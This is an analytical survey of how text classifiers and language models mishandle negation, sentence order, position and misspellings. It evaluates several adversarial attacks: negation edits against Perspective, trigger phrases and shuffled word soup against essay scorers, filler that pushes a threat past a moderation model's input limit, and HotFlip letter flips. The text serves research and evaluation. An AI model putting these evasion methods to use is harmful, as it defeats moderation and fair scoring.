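The scope of a negation can also be ambiguous. If a tester puts "not" before "stupid" in "They are stupid and ignorant with no class", the new sentence could mean that the whole description is false, or only that they aren't stupid, in which case the other two insults still apply. A program that looks for the word after "not" can't tell which meaning is intended.

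### Negating the insults in a toxic comment

In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2023) built an automatic attack of this kind against Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment systems.

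The attack has four steps:

1. Take comments from a public and a private test set that Jigsaw compiled.
2. Query Perspective to find the words that raise each comment's score most.
3. Put "not" before those words.
4. Assume that the result is harmless, and count it as correctly classified if its score is below 0.5.

This attack needs only black-box access. It also uses word scores differently from the attacks on question-answering models, where Mudrakarta and colleagues chose nouns with low scores. Here the attacker uses high-scoring words to decide where to insert "not", which the model is expected to ignore.

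The attack produced 382 sentences from the public set and 418 from the private one. Perspective classified one sentence from each group (0.3%) as non-toxic.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also used nine insults that University of Washington researchers had negated in 2017. According to the AI Incident Database, Perspective failed to give such phrases a low score at the time. One of the nine, a comment on climate change, ended by calling anyone who disagreed an idiot. Negating it lowered its toxicity score from 0.952 to 0.8, so the "not" evidently had some effect, but far too little for Perspective to class the comment as non-toxic.

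### Reversing the score of a negated phrase

To repair this from the outside, Alexiou and Mertoguno wrote a program that sits between the comment and the service. It splits the comment into phrases and gets a toxicity score, TS, for each. If a phrase is negated, it replaces the score with 1 − TS. The corrected score for the comment is a weighted average:

corrected score = Σ wᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 − TSᵢ for a negated phrase and TSᵢ for any other

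In one version, the weight wᵢ is the phrase's share of the words. Suppose the two phrases in the comment "The film is slow. You are not an idiot" have scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The first has four words and the second has five. Without the reversal, the average is (4 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9)/9, or about 0.59, so the comment counts as toxic. With the reversal, the second score becomes 0.1 and the average falls to about 0.14.

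Another version queries Perspective repeatedly to estimate how much weight the service itself gives each phrase. A different method replaces the negated word with an antonym, so that "not stupid" might become "clever", and scores the new sentence. These are the shares of negated comments that each method classified as non-toxic:

| Method | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3% | 0.3% |
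| Reversal, weighted by word count | 82% | 87% |
| Reversal, weights estimated from Perspective | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms, first version | 42% | 40% |
| Antonyms, second version | 37% | 40% |

The antonym method does badly partly because many swear words have no antonym. Its full form is also very slow, because it tries five antonyms for each negated word, generates ten paraphrases of every resulting sentence, and waits a second between queries. A comment with three negated words would produce 5³ = 125 sentences and 1,250 paraphrases, which would take about 21 minutes to score.

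### How much the Perspective results prove

The figures depend on the assumption that every edited comment is harmless. Alexiou and Mertoguno report no human labels, so the share that are actually harmless is unknown, but their examples suggest it is well below 100%. The program picked out "scumbags" and "rot" in one private-set comment, but the comment also contains "Don't drop the soap", a joke about prison rape. They acknowledge that many highly toxic words remain in it, so a high toxicity score for the edited version may be correct.

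Other edits don't produce coherent English. One comment in the public set is a string of five words, most of them obscene, and putting "not" in front of the swear words produces something with no clear meaning. As with shuffled text, it's hard to call a toxic label on such a comment an error. The 99.7% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often Perspective fails on valid edits, though that rate could still be high, since Perspective failed on nearly everything.

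The results for the correction rule are weaker still. Every sentence in the two main test sets contains an inserted "not", and the right answer is always "non-toxic". A program that called every comment harmless would therefore score 100% and beat all the methods in the table. Testing whether the rule corrects too much would have required comments that stay toxic despite a negation. For example, if the rule treated "You are not only stupid" as negated, it would change a score of 0.9 to 0.1 and let the insult through.

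The formula also fails when the negated phrase is harmless. "You are a doctor" might score 0.02, and reversing that would give "You are not a doctor" a score of 0.98, unless the program first checked that the original phrase was toxic.

Something like this seems to have happened in the climate comment experiment. Perspective also scores severe toxicity and obscenity, which Alexiou and Mertoguno reported only for reference. The word-count version lowered the comment's toxicity from 0.8 to 0.107 but raised its obscenity from 0.215 to 0.855. The version with estimated weights lowered toxicity to 0.17 but raised severe toxicity from 0.335 to 0.596. Computing 1 − TS turns a low score into a high one, so a moderator who used all three scores would still have flagged the comment.

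The date of the tests is uncertain too. Alexiou and Mertoguno posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026, but they had presented it at a conference in July 2023 and accessed several of its web references in April 2022. They probably tested a version of Perspective from 2022 or the first half of 2023.

Jigsaw has changed the model without notice at other times. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The 0.3% may therefore not describe the current service.

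Few people can still test how Perspective handles negation. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, and the company stopped considering new requests for access after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but a negation test also needs a score for the edited version of each text, which an archive can't provide for new edits.

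### Earlier tests with known labels

Testers can avoid much of the labelling problem by writing the sentences themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a program fills the slots from word lists. This produces hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food", all with the same label. Google's sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

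They tested Google's service along with those of Microsoft and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews, whose accuracy on the usual test set was 92.7% and 94.8%. These are the failure rates, in percent, for a selection of the tests:

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
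|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is Australian. | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
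| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The models could recognize emotional words, with failure rates from 0% to 15% on short sentences that had a plainly positive or negative adjective and no negation. They made more errors when the negation was far from the word it governed. Microsoft's service handled "not poor" fairly well but always failed when the negation came at the end of the sentence. A model that reverses the sentiment of the word right after "not" would behave this way.

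The commercial services showed a different fault on neutral sentences. They rarely got these wrong without a negation, but with one they failed on 40% to 74%. They probably counted "not" as a sign of a complaint, which is oversensitivity, since ignoring the word couldn't have caused these failures. BERT and RoBERTa failed almost as often on neutral sentences without a negation, so their high failure rates have little to do with "not". Their training data had no neutral label, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a middling probability as neutral.

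A model can also get a perfect score by following a crude rule. In a second set of tests, BERT and RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. RoBERTa made no errors on pairs whose meanings differed because of a "not", such as questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased". But it failed on 88.6% of pairs that meant the same despite the "not", such as questions about becoming "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". It appears to have learned that a "not" in only one of the questions makes them different.

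Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote a similar set of tests for hate speech, *HateCheck*. It covers 29 abilities, which they chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. They also had annotators check the labels, which Alexiou and Mertoguno did not do. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) quotes one of the negation tests, "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", which should be labelled non-hateful. A program replaces [IDENTITY] with the name of a group.

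The study tested two versions of BERT, Perspective, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. All four consistently misclassified negated hate and counter-speech, in which people reject or condemn hateful remarks. Röttger and colleagues attribute much of this to the models overreacting to particular words, such as slurs. In the 200 invented reviews, one strong word likewise decided the label, whatever came before it.

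### Moderation services in 2024

A later audit gives a milder picture. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports tests of Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. Two researchers read a random sample of the services' errors, 928 harmless texts that a service had flagged and 1,086 hateful ones that it had missed, and assigned each a likely cause:

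| Share of errors | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by mistake because of negation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Flagged by mistake, counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Missed because of negation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The study concludes that negation seems to cause the services fewer problems than implicit hate or neutral mentions of a minority. This fairly describes ordinary errors, but it doesn't show that the services handle negation correctly. The table gives each problem's share of the errors, and negation's share depends on how often people in the sample used it. If negated insults were rare, a service could misread every one and they would still make up almost none of its errors.

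The audit may also have hidden some cases because it used SHAP scores to assign causes, which makes it better at finding services that misuse a negation than ones that overlook it. In the researchers' example of a negation error, "not" contributed significantly to the wrong decision. But if a service ignores "not", the word has no influence, so its SHAP score should be close to zero. Such an error could easily end up in another category, such as counter-speech.

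### Text embeddings

Many classifiers and search engines work from the output of a sentence encoder, also called an embedding model, which should give sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested how these models handle the word "not".

One comparison tested nine recent models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. Eight models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

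That example is harder than average. In a larger test, the models had to pick out the true paraphrase when the only alternative was a simple negation, so guessing would give 50%. Eight recent models were right 77% of the time on average, and two older ones 73%. Cao also used a harder test called SemAntoNeg, with three choices that mix negations and antonyms, so that a model has to recognise that "not bad" is close to "good":

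| Models | Accuracy on SemAntoNeg |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Two older embedding models | 33.3% |
| Eight recent embedding models | 58.6% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, built on a large language model | 81.8% |

The older models did no better than guessing, so there has been progress. But a model's size and its use of a language model as a base don't guarantee a good score. Two other embedding models built on language models scored only 55.0% and 58.5%.

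An embedding may still encode the "not" even when the result is poor. Cao found that some of the numbers in an embedding carry more information about negation than others. For each position k in the embedding, he measured how much more it raised the similarity of the paraphrase than that of the negation, and averaged this over the training examples to get v̄ₖ. He then weighted each position in proportion to e^(a·v̄ₖ), where a larger a puts more emphasis on negation, without changing the embedding model itself.

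Learning weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the eight recent models' average score on the remaining examples from 59.2% to 73.7%, and learning them from 1,000 examples raised it to 75.2%. The standard similarity measure had obscured the negation by giving too much weight to information about the topic. A low score on these tests therefore doesn't prove that a classifier built on the same embeddings will ignore "not", because the classifier learns its own weights. Whether it learns useful weights depends on how much they improve its predictions on the training data.

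Developers haven't given negation more weight everywhere because ignoring it is sometimes useful. For example, someone searching for articles about polar bears and obesity probably also wants to see the studies that found no effect. Cao therefore recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation decides the answer.

### Large language models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models by Truong and colleagues. They found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at detecting negation, and sometimes worse. Only training models to follow instructions helped.

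More recent open-weight models are often influenced by a negation but still answer wrongly, as the "cannot fly" prompt showed. *How Language Models Process Negation* tests which of two answers models prefer on 648 positive prompts and their negated versions, such as one about an animal that is not an amphibian. Six models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. In at least 95% of cases, the negation still shifted their preference toward the correct answer.

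Disabling attention modules in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to only 64–69%.

Newer and larger models make the same mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit. These are the shares of cases in which it gave the same answer afterwards:

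| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The test avoids the usual difficulty of deciding the true label because "Madrid" is certainly wrong, even though the negated question has many right answers. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better than smaller ones, unlike in the 2023 study.

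Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but the questions are still odd. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who received such a question might well assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". So the percentages probably overstate how often these models would misread a "not" in an ordinary review or comment.

Their explanation of the failures is more relevant to classification. Inside the models they examined, a negation weakens the parts that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". When a model is very confident in the original answer, the weakening isn't enough and the model still gives that answer. Models did repeat the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and also when it was itself the default alternative. If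 sentiment and toxicity work similarly, an attacker should negate the strongest words in a text, as Alexiou and Mertoguno did.

There is less evidence on yes-or-no judgments, which are closer to classification. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites Elkins and Chun (2026), who found that open-weight models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when a simple negation expressed the prohibition, and 100% of the time when a compound one did. The benchmark paper adds that accuracy differs dramatically depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the separate word "not", even when the content is the same. A tester can check for this by changing "unlikely" to "not likely". This should not change the label, so if the prediction changes, the model depends on the form of the negation and not its meaning.

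### What the errors cost

A moderation system that ignores negation mostly harms people who weren't trying to fool it, because an abuser gains nothing from writing "You are not an idiot". The system may remove a comment saying that nobody deserves to die for their religion. Hartmann and colleagues list two such errors among Perspective's known failures: it mislabels counter-speech as hate, and it over-moderates slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The people the filter is meant to protect are the most likely to write these comments.

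The damage from a misread "not" depends on what the platform does with flagged comments. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) finds that full automation would either remove a great deal of harmless text or miss much of the hate, in every language it covers. But the classifiers ranked texts well enough that about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. If a platform sends the highest-scoring texts to human reviewers instead of deleting them automatically, a reviewer can correct the error in a few seconds, before the author loses the comment.

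Perspective's errors could also affect language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 in which they used it to evaluate the models or flag risky prompts. A filter that mistakes denials for insults would remove some of the sentences that could help a model learn the difference.

In other uses, the error causes a system to treat a denial as an assertion. Cao notes that some developers grade a chatbot's answers by how similar their embeddings are to those of a reference answer. A chatbot that said polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity could then score higher than one that gave the right answer in different words.

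## What happens when a classifier ignores where in a text something stands?

The swaps and negations described so far mostly change a single sentence. In a longer text, the order of the sentences can also decide the right answer. Suppose a software company uses a classifier to find messages reporting that an update broke its app. The classifier should find "I installed the update. The app started crashing." If the two sentences are swapped, the message no longer reports that problem, because the crashes came before the update.

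Position can mean three different things:

- a token's index, which is its number counting from the start of the text
- a sentence's place in the document, such as the opening or the end
- the order of ideas, or which sentence comes before which

A long greeting at the top of the message changes the first two but not the third. Usually only the order of ideas matters to the right answer. A classifier can therefore fail by ignoring that order, or by depending too much on place, for instance by using only the opening. Here is how each fault would affect the message about the update:

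| Edit | Right answer | Classifier that ignores order | Classifier that uses only the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sentences | changes | stays the same (wrong) | may change |
| Put a long greeting in front | stays the same | usually stays the same | may change (wrong) |
| Add "It turned out that my phone was broken" at the end of a long message | changes | may change | stays the same (wrong) |

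Using only the opening of a text makes a classifier both oversensitive to a greeting there and insensitive to a correction at the end.

### How a model receives position

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, processes tokens one at a time, combining each new token x_t with a summary of everything before it: h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t). It receives no position numbers, so order affects the result only because each step builds on the last.

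Transformers instead rely on position embeddings or rotated vectors. BERT has embeddings for only the first 512 positions, so software usually cuts longer texts off there. Models such as Llama rotate each token's vectors by angles proportional to the token's position, so when the model compares tokens at positions m and n, the result depends on the distance n − m.

None of these methods directly encodes which sentence is the conclusion or which of two events came first. The model has to learn that from its training data.

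### Shuffled essays with almost the same score

Teachers mark essays partly on how well they are organised, so automatic essay scorers should respond to sentence order. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested whether three of them do in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*. These scorers output a number instead of a label, so they count as insensitive if the score barely changes when a reader would give a different one.

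The essays came from a 2012 competition. High school students had written them in response to eight prompts, and two people had marked each one. The researchers tested 100 essays per prompt on each of these models:

- SkipFlow, a recurrent network with extra features meant to capture coherence
- MANN, which compares an essay with stored examples of each grade
- a scorer built on BERT

Their agreement with human markers was 0.76, 0.78 and 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

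The researchers first computed Integrated Gradients with an empty essay as the baseline. In one sample essay, about censorship in libraries, the method assigned no attribution to any word after the first 30% of the text for SkipFlow, while MANN's attributions covered the whole essay. BERT's attributions went mostly to the markers that its software adds to every text, but this may reflect the method more than the model. In the tests with planted shortcuts, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline often failed to rank BERT's decisive token first.

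Next, they deleted words from the essays, starting with those that had the least attribution. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT scorer kept 95% of its original agreement with human markers, and the other two models could handle even more deletions. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, an earlier study of SkipFlow and MANN, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) found that, on average, 31% of an essay's words were enough for SkipFlow to give a score within one point of the original, and 51.5% for MANN.

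Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for BERT. The scores that changed rose about as often as they fell. The attributions changed by less than 0.002%. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models had essentially become bag-of-words models, which respond to the words in a text but not their order.

The small changes in score are good evidence for MANN and BERT. The 0.002% average change in attribution adds less to that evidence than it seems to. A text's attributions add up to its score minus the baseline's score, so if the score barely changes, the gains and losses of individual words must nearly cancel out. An average that includes both would be close to zero even if many words' attributions had changed a great deal. Parekh and colleagues don't say how they averaged, but they report a negative average for SkipFlow after word shuffling, which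 suggests that gains and losses did offset each other.

SkipFlow doesn't fit the bag-of-words description well. A pure word counter would give the same score in any order, but SkipFlow's score changed by 10% when whole sentences were shuffled. The 2020 paper attributes this to SkipFlow depending mainly on the opening, so its score changes when different sentences move there. That would also explain why shuffling all the words changed its scores less, by about 7%. The opening then contains a random sample of the essay's words, which probably resembles the whole essay more closely than a few randomly chosen sentences do.

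### Word soup and a flat Earth

These findings suggest two attacks. The first removes most of the essay:

1. Compute an attribution for every word.
2. Keep only the 40% of words with the highest attributions.
3. Shuffle them and submit the result for scoring.

The second attack puts a false statement, such as "the world is flat", at the start of an otherwise unchanged essay. Singla and colleagues give one example of each, with scores out of 30:

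| Text | SkipFlow | MANN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, original | 25 | 16 | 4 |
| First essay, top 40% of words, shuffled | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Second essay, original | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| Second essay, false statement at the start | 25 | 18 | 22 |

BERT had given the first essay only 4 points, so that score could not fall far. MANN's result for that essay also looks unusually good for the attacker. In the 2020 figures for one prompt, keeping the top 40% of words lowered MANN's score for 88% of essays, by an average of about 6% of the scale. Doing the same raised SkipFlow's score for 59% of essays, partly because some of the deleted words had been lowering the score.

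The false statements show that position affects attribution in both models in the 2020 study. About 70% of a statement's words ranked among the top fifth by attribution when it opened the essay, compared with about 30% when it came at the end. If attribution depended only on which words were present, the two figures would be the same. SkipFlow seemed to ignore the end of the essay in the censorship sample, but the 30% figure shows that it doesn't always do so.

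To check whether the scores should have changed, Singla and colleagues showed two expert raters 50 samples from each group of tests, alongside the original essays. The raters agreed that every edit meant to expose insensitivity should lower the score, except for word substitutions, where they recommended a lower score in 78% of cases. They often commented that they couldn't understand the edited text.

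This is a stronger check than most shuffling studies include, but the raters said only which way the score should move. They didn't mark the edited essays, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen. The right amount probably varies a lot. Answers to one prompt averaged only four sentences, and shuffling those may do much less damage than shuffling a long story.

### Three words that change the score

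A few added words can also shift the same models' scores more than they should. The researchers looked for triggers, short phrases that change the score of almost any essay. They started with "the" repeated three times and used gradients to replace each word with one expected to push the scores further in the chosen direction. Finding a trigger requires white-box access, but anyone can then use it without that access. This makes it far more practical in an exam than a word soup tailored to a single essay.

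Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one prompt, by an average of half the scale. Human raters thought adding trigger phrases like this should lower the score slightly.

That was one of the best triggers. According to the paper's text, phrases of three or five words worked more than 95% of the time, but the results in its own table are much weaker. Across the five prompts shown, three-word triggers raised the scores of 41% to 100% of essays and lowered the scores of 14% to 81%. The table also has no results for random words, which would raise some scores by chance.

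Trigger words received about three times the attribution of ordinary words. The researchers therefore trained a small network to detect essays containing triggers, using only the attributions of the words. It was right 94.3% of the time on triggers that weren't in its training data.

### Detecting shuffled text by perplexity

Attributions hardly change when an essay is shuffled, so Singla and colleagues needed a different detector for insensitivity attacks. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words it is

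perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

One detector used GPT-2, trained on ordinary essays, to compute each essay's perplexity. An algorithm then learned the normal range and flagged any essay outside it. On three prompts, the detector accepted more than 99% of normal essays and flagged 98% to 100% of shuffled ones. It also flagged all the grammatical nonsense from an essay generator and 80% to 83% of essays with substituted words.

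The paper gives a single result for shuffling sentences and shuffling words, although shuffled sentences should be much harder to detect. If shuffling the sentences of a 250-word, 12-sentence essay lowers the log probability of the first three words in each sentence by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by 36/250, or 0.144, which raises perplexity by about 15%. If shuffling the words lowers the log probability of every word by 3, perplexity becomes about 20 times as high. Ordinary essays could easily differ from one another by 15%, so a detector that is nearly perfect on shuffled words might miss many shuffled sentences.

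A false opening such as "the world is flat" is ordinary English, so perplexity probably wouldn't expose it either. The researchers don't report testing this.

In a small pilot with a language-testing company, three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool its scorer. The detectors worked well against generated nonsense, repetition and trigger words, with an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, but poorly against bad grammar and partial copies of the question (0.48). The list of strategies people tried doesn't include reordering sentences, which makes sense because someone who has written an orderly essay gains nothing by shuffling it. A scorer that ignores sentence order mainly harms students who organise their work well, because they get no credit for it.

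### Do newer essay scorers notice?

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, ran a similar test on newer models. They shuffled sentences either within each paragraph or across the whole essay. In a separate test, they swapped 30% of the words in half of the sentences. These are the average changes on essays from an English exam, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Scorer | Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | Sentences shuffled across the essay | Words swapped |
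|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.01 | −0.01 | −1.26 |
| RoBERTa | −0.19 | −0.02 | −1.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.41 |

BERT and RoBERTa lowered their scores by more than a point when words within a sentence were swapped, so they were not bag-of-words models. Reordering the sentences hardly changed the scores. Wang and colleagues present this as a disagreement with the 2021 result. The training data may explain the disagreement, since their scorers learned from essays by English learners, where faulty word order is a useful sign of a low grade.

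The large language models responded more to sentence order, but it's unclear whether a fall in score of 0.2 to 0.4 is large enough, because nobody re-marked the shuffled essays. Annotators who compared GPT-4's written feedback on the original and shuffled versions, without seeing the essays, could identify the edit in only 40% of cases for shuffling within paragraphs and 20% for shuffling across the essay.

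GPT-4's scores also agreed with human marks much less than BERT's did (0.38 against 0.74) when GPT-4 was given no example essays. A developer who chose between the two by their agreement with human marks would therefore have picked BERT, which ignored sentence order.

A lower score doesn't prove that a model is judging organisation specifically. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) studied 25 open-weight language models and found internal directions that corresponded to criteria such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. Shifting a model's internal values along the direction for the criterion that an essay had failed changed the score hardly more than shifting them along the direction for another criterion. Cohesion in this study concerns linking words, not sentence order, but the models seem to use one general measure of quality that any defect can lower.

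Some scorers should ignore how a text is organised. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer developed by their employer that uses GPT-5 models to assess skills such as teamwork from short answers, where writing quality isn't supposed to count. They didn't test sentence order, but they did add a second copy of each answer to the original, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5. They cite an earlier transformer scorer for which the same edit raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

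### When the decisive passage comes late

Document classifiers can have the opposite problem of depending too much on place. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. By default, it accepts 512 tokens. The question and its options come first, so the space left for the text is

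space for the text = 512 − tokens used by the question and options − 1

For their sentiment question, that leaves 485 tokens. The software drops anything beyond that from the end of the text.

They took 177 short texts with known labels and placed each one at different points in a document of about 1,800 tokens, surrounded by office notices that had no bearing on the question. They tested the released model and two versions with further training, one on short texts and one that included long documents:

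| Place of the decisive text | Released model | Trained on short texts | Trained on long documents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the very start | 60.5% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| After 100 tokens of notices | 38.4% | 34.5% | 74.0% |
| Beyond the limit | 26.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |

The first two rows use a higher limit of 2,048 tokens, so the whole document fitted. Guessing would give 27%. A few sentences of office news placed before the decisive passage removed most of the advantage over guessing in two of the models, even though they received the whole passage. Adding more of this kind of text after the passage, which lengthened the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens, did no further harm.

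An attacker can add filler to a text without access to the model, and because the filler is fluent English, a perplexity detector is unlikely to flag it. The model never receives text beyond its input limit, so no edit there can change the prediction. For example, someone could hide a threat from a moderation model by placing it after a harmless opening long enough to fill the limit.

The released version of the model was 57% confident on average whether or not it had received the decisive text, so its confidence does not show when that text is missing. If a company accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence, it would still accept 17% of the answers given without the decisive text, and 71% of those would be wrong.

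Which of two conflicting passages Laya favours depends on how far apart they are. When Khan and T put two passages with conflicting sentiment next to each other, the released model followed the later one in 68% of cases. With 900 tokens between them, it followed the first in 71% of cases, or 84% when the limit cut off the second. The documents were all artificial and a language model labelled them, so these figures describe one family of models under test conditions. The model loses any text beyond the limit, whatever the document.

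### Why models come to favour openings

*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists several suspected causes of positional bias. Many writers, especially journalists, put the most important information first. Developers often cut off the ends of long texts, so models train mostly on beginnings. The way embedding models learn to match related texts may also contribute.

A preference for early text can improve a model's test results. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined models that search for relevant documents. Models that had learned this preference did better on standard tests where the relevant passage tended to come early, and worse on SciFact, where it was less concentrated at the start.

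A model that ignores position entirely can't favour the start of a text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) moved the relevant passage towards the end of documents and found that embedding models became much worse at finding it, while BM25, a decades-old formula based on word counts, was largely unaffected. But because BM25 ignores word order, it also can't distinguish a text in which an update came before a crash from one in which the same words put the crash first.

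Large language models can have trouble with the middle of a long text. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-3.5's performance could fall by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle of its input. It also finds that models that reason at length before answering show less of this bias. This evidence comes from question answering. A company that classifies millions of messages may also not want to pay for long reasoning on each one.

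*LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple test for classifiers built on language models, but reports no results. The tester removes the start, middle or end of each document, perhaps 30% of it, and counts how often the label changes. The counts would be hard to interpret, because removing a passage can change the right answer. Moving an independent passage is a cleaner test of reliance on position, since the document keeps all its content. To test whether a classifier ignores order, the tester needs passages whose order matters, such as the update and the crash, and a reader to confirm that swapping them changes the right answer.

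## How do these attacks differ from character-level attacks?

The attacks described so far exploit a classifier's insensitivity. They change what the text means, mostly without misspelling words, and the classifier's prediction stays the same. Character-level attacks instead exploit oversensitivity. They change a few letters or add a stray symbol, as in "idiiot" or "st.upid", and the classifier changes its prediction even though people still recognise the word.

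### How a misspelling changes a prediction

A correct prediction often depends on a few informative words. Misspelling one of them removes or distorts that evidence, in a way that depends on how the model receives text:

- A model with a fixed list of words replaces anything not on the list with an "unknown" symbol, so "beautful" tells it no more than a random string would.
- A model such as BERT breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for a multilingual version of BERT, while "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro".
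- A model that reads individual letters can process any string, but one changed letter may make a word resemble a different one. In the model that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked in *HotFlip*, the word closest to "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how fast nine embedding models got worse as they corrupted more of the text. The results closely fitted the curve

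quality on corrupted text / quality on clean text = e^(−kε)

where ε is the share of words deleted or letters replaced at random, and a larger k means a faster decline. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57, so deleting 10% of the words leaves about 86% of the original quality. For replaced letters, k was between 5.68 and 8.70, so replacing 10% of the letters leaves only 42% to 57%.

One study attributes the difference to tokenization. At the same rate of corruption, replacing letters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did. Part of that ratio probably comes from measuring the rate in letters for one attack and in words for the other, since replacing 10% of letters puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10% of them.

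### Choosing the letter with gradients

HotFlip, which needs white-box access, became a standard early method for choosing which letter to change. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* describes it as very popular, fast and simple.

Let J be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Each position in the text enters the model as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for every other letter. The gradient therefore has a value for every possible letter at every position, including letters that aren't in the text. For changing letter a at position i into letter b, HotFlip estimates

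increase in loss ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

and picks the change with the highest estimate. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols, trying every one-letter change would take 13,800 queries. HotFlip estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the model. To change several letters, it keeps the ten most promising versions at each step and extends them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model that sorts news into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on Soweto's centenary moved the model's prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). The attack succeeded on 98.16% of texts. In a related run that allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack changed 4.18% on average. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on unedited texts and 85.71% on attacked ones.

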